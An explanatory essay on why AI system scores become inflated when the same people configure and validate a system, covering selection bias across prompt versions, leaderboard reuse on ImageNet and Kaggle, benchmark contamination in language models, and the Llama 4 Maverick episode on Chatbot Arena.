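# Separating the people who configure an AI system from those who validate it

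## What is being separated, and how a score can mislead

Configuring an AI system means choosing anything that changes how it behaves, such as its training data, training rewards, prompts (the standing written instructions it works from) or the version released to customers. Validating it means measuring whether the configured system does what people claim it does, so that someone can decide whether to release, buy or use it. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of validation from an international standard, which is confirmation by "objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

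The same team often configures and validates an AI system. This is convenient because the people who built a system know where it is likely to break, but it also makes their figures hard to trust, mostly for reasons other than dishonesty.

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer customers' messages about late parcels and refunds. It rents a language model from an AI developer instead of training its own. To configure the assistant, its engineers write the prompt, set the threshold for handing a conversation to a human, and build the scaffold, which is the software around the model that lets it look up an order, issue a refund and carry on for several steps. They then run the assistant on 200 past customer requests, count the ones it resolved, and tell management that it succeeds 77% of the time. Management wants to know whether 77% is a good estimate of how the assistant will do next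 month with new customers.

That depends on what the engineers did with the 200 requests beforehand. Machine-learning practice divides data into three parts. Developers fit a model to training data, compare versions of it on development data, and estimate its real performance on held-out data, which has influenced no choice about the system. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to the US Department of Defense, describes the usual routine: the developer sets aside some 10 to 20% of the training data for comparing candidate models, and a separate evaluator then tests the chosen model on data the developer has never seen. (Confusingly, the laboratory and most of the field call the set-aside portion "validation data", although developers tune on it. "Development data" is the clearer name.)

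Once a developer has received the test data, even if only to run the evaluation and report the result, the laboratory no longer counts that data as unseen and says that nobody should use it for future tests. By that standard, if the engineers compared prompts on the 200 customer requests, those requests are development data, whatever the file is called.

### Where the idea of separation comes from

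Accountants have long refused to let one person control a whole transaction. For example, two people sign a cheque, and the clerk who receives payments does not also approve writing off debts. This practice is called separation, or segregation, of duties. It is still routine, and *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the 2025 rulebook from the US government's audit office (GAO), has a section on it.

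Computer security adopted the idea. In 1973 Roger Needham observed that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, since no single accident or breach of trust can open it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson designed a security model for businesses. Military computer systems of the time mostly protected secrets, and Clark and Wilson argued that a company cares more about whether its records are correct. Under their rules, the person who certifies a program as fit to change those records must not run it.

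Something similar reached AI research in the same year, through speech recognition. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to organise its speech work around common tests, at first to guard against fraud. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, by Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), describes how to run an early round, using recorded speech and live talkers. In the developed form of these contests, a referee keeps the test data secret, runs each competitor's system on it and reports the score.

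Separation of duties works by forcing a thief to find an accomplice, and by giving a second person the chance to notice an honest mistake. But AI scores usually become inflated without dishonesty or error. A score can be too high even when every measurement behind it is correct, so a second person's approval may have no effect.

Four things can go wrong when the people who configure a system also validate it. They may pick the configuration that scored best by luck. Test content may leak into the system. They can use their discretion over what to test and how to grade it, and they have a stake in the result.

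### Picking the luckiest of fifty

Suppose the engineers write fifty versions of the assistant, with different prompts and thresholds, and each version would resolve 70% of requests in the long run. They test every version on 200 requests. A version will rarely score exactly 70%. The standard error of a score, roughly the typical gap between the score and the true rate, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Some versions score 66%, some 73%, and the engineers keep the one with the highest score.

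If the fifty errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 7.3 points, so the best version scores about 77%. On 200 new requests, the same version scores 70% on average, because its higher score came from chance. A single version chosen in advance would reach 77% less than one time in fifty. A standard 95% interval that ignores the other forty-nine versions runs from about 71% to 83%, which excludes the true value of 70%.

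Economists call this the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated its value most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence that includes the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope. The winning bids in that sale totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

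The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions. For smaller groups, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give multipliers of 1.03 standard errors for the best of four and 1.77 for the best of sixteen, so the assistant's expected top scores would be about 73% and 76%. A larger test helps more. With 800 requests instead of 200, the standard error halves, and the best of fifty would score a little under 74%.

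Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer does some good. Suppose their true rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner then scores about 79% on average, and its true rate is a little over 72%. The company has a better assistant than it would have got by choosing at random. Its mistake was to report the score it had used to make the choice, which is about six points too high.

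This holds even when nobody trains a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for researchers who use language models to label texts, explains that prompt writers use a separate evaluation set to keep their choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate. That bias can arise even if the model has memorised none of the items.

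The 77% figure depends on each version's chance error being independent of the others', which is usually not the case in practice. Engineers normally test all fifty versions on the same 200 requests, so the versions share part of the error. If the 200 include many requests that no version can handle, every version scores low. Shared error raises or lowers all the scores together without changing their ranking, so only the error specific to each version inflates the winner's score. If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all versions, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With half of the variance common, the inflation falls from 7.3 points to about 5.2, and the best version scores about 75%. If all fifty versions succeeded and failed on exactly the same requests, there would be no inflation. *Decision System Engineering* has a formula of the same form, √(V(1 − λ)) · m_N,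 where V is the variance of the score's whole error.

A half is plausible. Hu and Tang measured how far each rewritten instruction improved on the one it was meant to replace, and between 44 and 60% of the error variance in those gains was specific to each rewrite. The shared part stays in the reported figure as ordinary sampling error. All the scores in the table can therefore still be a few points too high or too low, and comparing more versions on the same requests will not reveal it.

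Hu and Tang, of Meta and Microsoft, measured this effect in real systems. They let small language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and kept a rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction on a small test. They also scored the results on 600 held-out items that played no part in the selection. When the small test had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. This excess comes from many rounds of selection on the same items, whereas the fifty assistants went through only one round.

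Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found a milder case. They tuned prompts for eleven openly available models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and compared the retained prompts on a separate pool of questions. The best prompt's score on the pool used to select it was about 1 to 3 points above their reference figure, though some of that gap reflects a difference in reporting rules rather than luck. Even a small bias can reverse a decision when versions score close together. On the maths questions, with prompts found by random search, the best prompt's score and the reference figure agreed on whether tuning had beaten the untuned default in only 21 of 44 comparisons.

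### Leaks, discretion and stakes

Leakage can raise a score without any luck, and making the test longer does not by itself prevent this. Suppose an engineer reads the sixty requests that the assistant failed and pastes twelve of them into the prompt as worked examples, with the right answers. The assistant now gets those twelve right and its score rises from 70% to 76%, but it may be little or no better for next month's customers. This is an example of contamination, which means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the material that somebody trained or tuned the system on. It can happen without anyone at the company knowing, if the test is public and the model's developer collected it with other text from the web. Scores leak information too. An engineer who never sees an item but gets a new score after every change can gradually fit the system to the test, and there are mathematical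 limits on how much a test can be reused this way and still give reliable scores.

Discretion in scoring can distort a result as much as tuning can, even when nothing has been tuned. Suppose one version of the assistant handles 200 requests, resolving 140 and failing 40. In the other 20 conversations the customer stopped replying, either because they were satisfied or because they had given up. Counting those conversations as failures gives a score of 70%, leaving them out gives 78%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. Each rule has a reasonable argument behind it, and an engineer who has seen all three results will find it easy to prefer the argument for the score they want. Repeating the test won't expose this. If the engineer leaves out the unclear conversations, new requests graded by the same rule will keep producing 78%.

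The choice of test items can also skew a score. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warns that a test set with too little variety biases the estimate in a direction nobody can know beforehand, and that collecting more of the same kind of item makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the prompt template altered both the models' scores and their ranking.

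A stake in the result pushes all this in one direction. A team with a launch date can bias the score without cheating, just by checking bad results more carefully than good ones. Suppose that whenever the assistant scores below 70%, the engineers look for a flaw in the test, always find one, and run the assistant again on new items, while a score above 70% goes straight into the report. Although every run is done honestly, the average reported score is 71.3% for a system whose true rate is 70%. That bias is small, and a stake does more harm by influencing which version the team reports and what it does about the twenty silent customers.

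Financial auditing is the best-known example. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that biased judgment keeps even honest auditors from being impartial when they try. Psychologists who study the profession describe pressure that builds gradually without most auditors noticing, and most auditors think their own decisions are perfectly justified. Readers can therefore doubt the score that AI engineers report for a system they configured without assuming the engineers are dishonest.

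### Three remedies that are easy to confuse

A company that says it has separated testing from development may have assigned the testing to different people, set up an information barrier (a rule or technical device that keeps test items and detailed results from the people who configure the system), or brought in a different organisation. Companies often combine these measures, but they address different problems.

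| Distortion | Different people | Information barrier | Different organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the luckiest version | No help if they report the winning score | Removes it | No help if it reports the winning score |
| Leaked test content | Helps only if they keep the items to themselves | Prevents new leaks | Helps only if it keeps the items to itself |
| Discretion over tests and grading | Helps if they set the rules | Little help | Helps if it sets the rules |
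| A stake in the answer | Helps somewhat; they share an employer | Little help | Helps most, depending on who pays |

The top row is surprising. Suppose the company appoints a scrupulous tester from another department. The engineers send over all fifty versions, the tester runs them on 200 requests and sends back fifty scores, and the company launches the best version and announces its score. If the errors are independent, that figure is again 77%. Using an honest tester from another department made no difference, and neither would using one from another firm. It would help if the tester kept back a second batch of requests and ran only the chosen version on it.

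One person working alone could do the same by locking a file and opening it only once. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the starting instruction and the current one on just 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points because 64 items is a small sample. A barrier removes the inflation but not this noise, which only more items can reduce.

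A barrier doesn't solve the problem of the twenty silent customers, though. If the engineers wrote the grading rule before they locked the file, their rule is locked in with it. The company needs someone else to decide what counts as success, preferably before anyone has seen a result.

Measure 1.3 of NIST's framework calls for "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", "independent assessors", or both to take part in regular assessments. The framework also describes keeping those who build and use models apart from those who verify and validate them as "a best practice", and says independent review should reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. These passages concern who does the assessing. Measure 1.3 does not address which data the developers may see or how many versions they may try before someone reports a score, so a company could follow it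 fully and still publish the 77%.

Colleagues from another team also need enough standing to stop a launch. Banking supervisors include this condition in what they call effective challenge. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, the US Commerce Department's NTIA says an audit should check, among other things, whether a "sufficiently empowered" person outside the system's development and operation reviews it internally.

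NTIA thought self-assessment was useful but unlikely to be enough, because organisations may evaluate themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. It also noted that a company's own testers have access to the relevant material, and in 2024 it judged internal evaluation to be more mature than external evaluation. An outside evaluator with no stake in the result but limited access to the system may well miss problems that an insider with a stake would have caught.

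Outsiders can also have a stake in the result. Companies hire and pay their own financial auditors and can dismiss them, which MIT Sloan Management Review names as a source of many of the challenges to auditors' independence. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract is in much the same position.

The defence arrangement that MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes avoids some of this. The developer is often a contractor and the evaluator is often a government team, so the evaluator is on the buyer's side and holds test data that the developer has not seen. This combines all three remedies. But the laboratory reported that in many cases the defence community had not followed good evaluation practice, and that worries about cost and schedule created a temptation to take shortcuts.

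## ImageNet and Kaggle: what happens when a test is reused for years

Image-recognition researchers spent most of the 2010s tuning their systems against the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Published scores influenced what other researchers tried next, so neither test set was strictly held out. In theory, this much reuse can badly inflate scores, but researchers who checked for inflation found surprisingly little.

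The ImageNet and Kaggle studies tested for adaptive overfitting, which occurs when people fit their choices to one test, raising their score on it more than on new items of the same kind. Contamination is a separate problem that needs its own evidence, and it matters more for language models.

### How far feedback can inflate a score

Take a single system, fixed before anyone looks at the test, and n test items drawn at random from the cases it will face. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score misses the true success rate by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

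√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Now suppose the people tuning the system have received B bits of feedback from the test, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that B bits can take at most 2^B different values. Whatever rule the tuners follow, each possible string of answers leads them to one final system. Their system is therefore one of at most 2^B, and in principle somebody could have listed them all before the test began. The margin has to hold for the whole list at once. The chance that it fails somewhere on the list is at most 2^B times the chance for one system, so the margin grows to:

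√( (B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

For a test of 2,000 items and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these figures:

| What the tuners learned from the test | Bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.0 points |
| Which of fifty versions, all written beforehand, scored best | 5.6 | 4.4 points |
| 20 pass/fail answers | 20 | 6.6 points |
| 20 exact scores | 219 | 19.7 points |

Exact scores reveal a lot about the test because each can take any of 2,001 values, which is about 11 bits. The engineers who picked the best of fifty assistants also saw exact scores, but they had written every version beforehand, so they could only end up with one of those fifty systems. Twenty exact scores can make the final result less reliable than fifty did if engineers use each score to write the next version.

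These are worst cases, because the margin has to cover every possible tuner, including one trying to extract the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on a contest with yes/no labels. The entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not, and voting adds up those advantages. With 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, 1,000 random submissions should bring the vote to roughly 61%. The entrant would still score 50% on fresh labels, having learned nothing about the task.

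An honest analyst can also get a misleadingly high score by reusing held-out data. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables that were pure noise. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not tiny in either, built a classifier from the 500 strongest, and scored it on the held-out examples. Its accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The held-out examples no longer provided a fair test because the analyst had already used them to choose the variables, even though that check seemed like a precaution.

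### Limiting what each answer reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, in which the analyst can access the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst may study the training data freely and submits each candidate system to Thresholdout, which computes its average score on both sets. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, Thresholdout returns the training score. The analyst already had that score, and so learns only that the two are close. If the difference is larger, Thresholdout returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

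The noise limits how much any single test item can affect an answer. This property, called differential privacy, comes from research on protecting personal records. In the simulation with pure-noise data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them concern overfitted systems. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives the limit on those as roughly the square of the holdout's size. But the constants in the theorem are large. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the answers to 20 questions are accurate to within 5 points, with a budget of one question about an overfitted system, requires about 4.5 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues ran their own experiment with settings that did not meet the proof's requirements, and said the proof's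 values were not meant for direct use.

The Ladder is simpler, and Blum and Hardt designed it for contests. The organiser's program stores the best score it has announced for each team. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, say one point, the program announces the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the team learns only that it has not clearly improved. With a one-point step, a team's announced score can rise at most about a hundred times, however often the team submits, so a limited number of bits can describe everything the team has learned, and the counting argument above gives a guarantee.

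On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack inflates scores in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the inflation by ten. The same increase raises the upper bound that the Ladder guarantees on its error by less than half.

Blum and Hardt also ran 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle through a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. The rankings barely changed. The Ladder would have hurt those entrants very little, but it would also have had little effect on overfitting, since hardly anyone had overfitted. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder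 that causes severe overfitting when the test is small.

### Rebuilding the tests

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs from Flickr. In most ImageNet papers, researchers developed their models on the same images they used to report results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test and found that classifiers scored 4 to 10 points lower on it than on the original, as reported in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The same four researchers then built a new ImageNet test and published both comparisons in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

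"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by copying the original procedure as closely as possible. For ImageNet, this meant taking Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and giving crowd workers the original labelling instructions. The new tests had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on them, losing 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

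Chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy. The rest had to come from adaptive overfitting or from the new images being harder, and distinguishing the two requires comparing many models. Later models had been tuned more, so if tuning to the test had produced their scores, they should have improved on the old images but not on the new ones. Instead, Recht and colleagues found that each extra point on the old test came with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. One early CIFAR-10 method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best recent model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. The rankings hardly changed. ImageNet's top model dropped to third, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, was 64th on both tests.

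A further experiment showed how easily the images could have become harder. Crowd workers had marked which photographs showed a given object, and some photographs won more votes than others. Recht and colleagues used the votes to assemble three ImageNet tests from the same pool, all with correct labels. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on images chosen to match the original test's voting pattern and by 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, but it rose by 2.1 points on the images selected most often. Changing how the images were chosen moved average accuracy by about 14 points, without any tuning.

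Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to harder images and thought adaptive reuse was an unlikely cause. They acknowledged that reuse might have contributed about equally to every model's drop, which their method would not detect. Harder images alone also widen the accuracy gaps between strong models, so a slope of 1.7 could hide mild overfitting. Settling the question requires new test items from exactly the same source as the old ones.

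### Kaggle's second scoreboard

Kaggle usually splits a contest's test data at random into a public part and a private part, without telling entrants which items are in which. Entrants submit predictions for all the items but see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the winner. Because the split is random, the private items are not systematically harder. Kaggle also keeps the answers on its server, so entrants cannot train on them. If a public score exceeds the private one, the gap therefore mostly reflects adaptive overfitting, apart from chance.

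Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 contests that used plain accuracy. In 33 of those, the two scores were nearly equal across all submissions. The busiest contest, with 35,247 submissions, showed little sign of a gap even among the top tenth, where overfitting should be worst. The top tenth scored about one point higher on the public items in a contest run for the insurer Allstate, and about one point higher on the private items in a speech-recognition contest.

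In a stricter check, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, most of all in the top tenth and least among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But the Allstate contest had almost 200,000 test items, enough to make a trivial difference statistically significant, and many entrants probably used the same software, so their errors were not independent. Some overfitting probably happened, but too little to matter to most people choosing a model.

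Five of the 34 contests had noticeably larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues traced one, about robots recognising surfaces, to a split that was not properly random. Another used brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had private test sets of 100 to 210 items. The researchers recommend using at least 10,000 test items.

People can overfit a leaderboard if they set out to. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, still a very good result in a field of nearly 2,000. On a leaderboard for ranking search results, *MS MARCO* (2021) found that the top public entry would be expected to come third or fourth on private queries, though there were only 45. *MLE-bench* (2024),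 which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, grades them against the private leaderboard to avoid this risk.

Years of reuse may have done so little harm for two reasons. Blum and Hardt suggested the first before anyone had measured the effect of reuse. Researchers who keep a change only when it clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work. Recht and colleagues add that the systems people try are much alike. They noticed that CIFAR-10 models made many of the same mistakes, which makes it harder to select a model that scored well by luck. Their data did not favour either explanation.

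A larger test also helps. If all 35,000 submissions to the busiest contest had been fixed in advance, the formula would give a margin of only 2.7 points on a 10,000-item test. None of this protects a team that follows every small change in its score on a small test, as the language models in Hu and Tang's experiments did.

### When the questions leak

The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle is reassuring about tuning against a reused test, but much less so for language models, because their training text from the web may include a public test and its answers.

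Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied Recht's method to this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private. They took more care to match the difficulty of the original than most later researchers have. People who were asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes, and two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

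Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A gap like this could come from contamination or adaptive overfitting, since both raise the public score. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how readily each model would generate the GSM8K questions, as a sign that it had seen them. Models that did so more readily tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having seen the questions. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or they may have picked the training snapshot that did best on the benchmark, which would be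 adaptive overfitting. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test problems. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral filtered the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

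Comparisons from 2026 disagree. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, compared 47 model configurations on public and private items and found none with visibly inflated public scores. *GreekMMLU* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between public and private scores, but the correlation would be just as high if every model gained five points from leaked questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), on Thai law, found gaps of at most 0.16 points across 13 models, but its questions are new and have had little time to leak, so the figure is more useful as a baseline for later models.

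*MCP-Atlas* (2026) found larger gaps on 500 public and 500 private tasks in which models use software tools. The gaps ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points and averaged 8.4 for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* sensibly calls the pattern an audit signal rather than contamination. Even a random split into halves of 500 can easily leave one half 3 points easier for everyone, so the differences between developers are more suspicious than the average gap. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored 3.8 points lower on the public items. Leaked questions would have raised those scores, so a gap of that size can arise without leaks.

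The evidence on coding is less settled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which public scores on a question-answering benchmark exceeded those on a carefully matched counterpart by up to 16 points, but notes that this does not establish a comparable gap for work on whole code repositories. Three months later, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported similar gaps between 89 programming tasks and versions altered in details such as the required file names. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may simply be harder, though, and the comparison includes no model known not to have seen the originals, whose scores could show how much harder.

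Its evidence of leaked questions is much stronger. The researchers gave four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers, and reproduced a typo. It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and 80% of those in GSM8K. DeepSeek's base model recited 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

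When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The lower figure understates its ability, because it could surely have solved some of those items anyway. The recitation therefore proves contamination without showing how much the original score was inflated.

### What a secret test adds when its users are honest

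Secrecy adds little for a team with a large test, honest habits and no leaks. In the Kaggle results, reuse usually inflated scores by a point or less, and a private set of 500 items has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, too wide to detect that. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test reuse makes machine learning more reliable. The case for secrecy is much stronger when the test has only a few hundred items.

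The other good reason to keep test questions secret is that they can leak into training data even when developers are honest. The developers of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, used the standard method to filter test questions out of that data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error. Outsiders couldn't have found such an error in most models, because the training data are private.

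Secret tests also become less reliable with use. To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the companies that run them, so they held back some spare problems in case the originals leaked. *NitiBench+* keeps 672 of its 1,670 questions in reserve for the same purpose.

Even when a test is kept secret, training data can contain its problems in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for such rewordings of test items. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. All the standard filters together caught at most 11% of these pairs. They then trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate such rewordings occur naturally. Accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points.

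Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, although the comparison benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance. If the result holds up, a private test built like the public one can confirm a score that is a poor measure of the wider skill. The close agreement in *GIM* and *GreekMMLU* can't rule this out. To check for it, a buyer needs a different kind of test item, preferably taken from the work the system will do.

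## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing which result to publish

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Anyone can type in a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed list of questions that could leak or become less useful through reuse. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the models' names. Developers therefore configure the models, strangers judge them blind, and a separate body counts the votes. Developers could still influence the ranking by testing several versions in private and having only one score published.

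Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each AI model i has a positive strength π_i, and the chance that i beats j is:

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena's software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the one in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%. Two models can be compared without a direct contest, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But the method assumes the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, and a developer who publishes only the best of several results breaks that assumption.

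### The Maverick that Meta did not release

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, quoted in a reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and it was different from the version people could download.

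LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the Llama 4 model that Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference. LMArena also said that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from developers, and that it was changing the rules.

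According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. The article also notes that LMArena had not expressly forbidden customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

LMArena then ranked the released version 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which adds that most of the models ahead of it had been around for some time. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of thirty places between two versions that Meta had tuned differently, so voters probably did prefer the experimental one. Its score may have been accurate, but people choosing a model could learn very little from it about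 the version they could get.

### Twenty-seven private versions

At the end of that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more versions. They had combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating when one of Cohere's models seemed to get fewer contests than its commercial rivals.

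*The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for private versions by collecting about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all in March, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months included Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so other developers may have tested as many versions at other times. Singh and colleagues also could not see the private scores, so they could not tell whether Meta published the highest of the 27. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, no longer names Meta and instead describes "one provider" that tested 27 versions before one model appeared publicly in second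 place.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few preferred developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, counting image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This fairly answers the charge that it favoured those two companies. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not been explicit, so smaller developers may not have known they could ask.

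### How many points the choice is worth

The two sides disagree most about how much a developer gains by testing many versions and publishing one. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of versions grew. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but their main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that the simulation therefore can't show how large the gain is on the real leaderboard. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

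The part of the gain that comes from luck is easy to estimate. For a model that wins about half its contests, with no ties, the standard error of its score is roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. If all the versions are equally good, the best of them will on average score too high by this much:

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
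| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table, and ties would narrow the gap. Gaining 100 points by picking the best of ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points in their scores, far more than luck produces. Most of that gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

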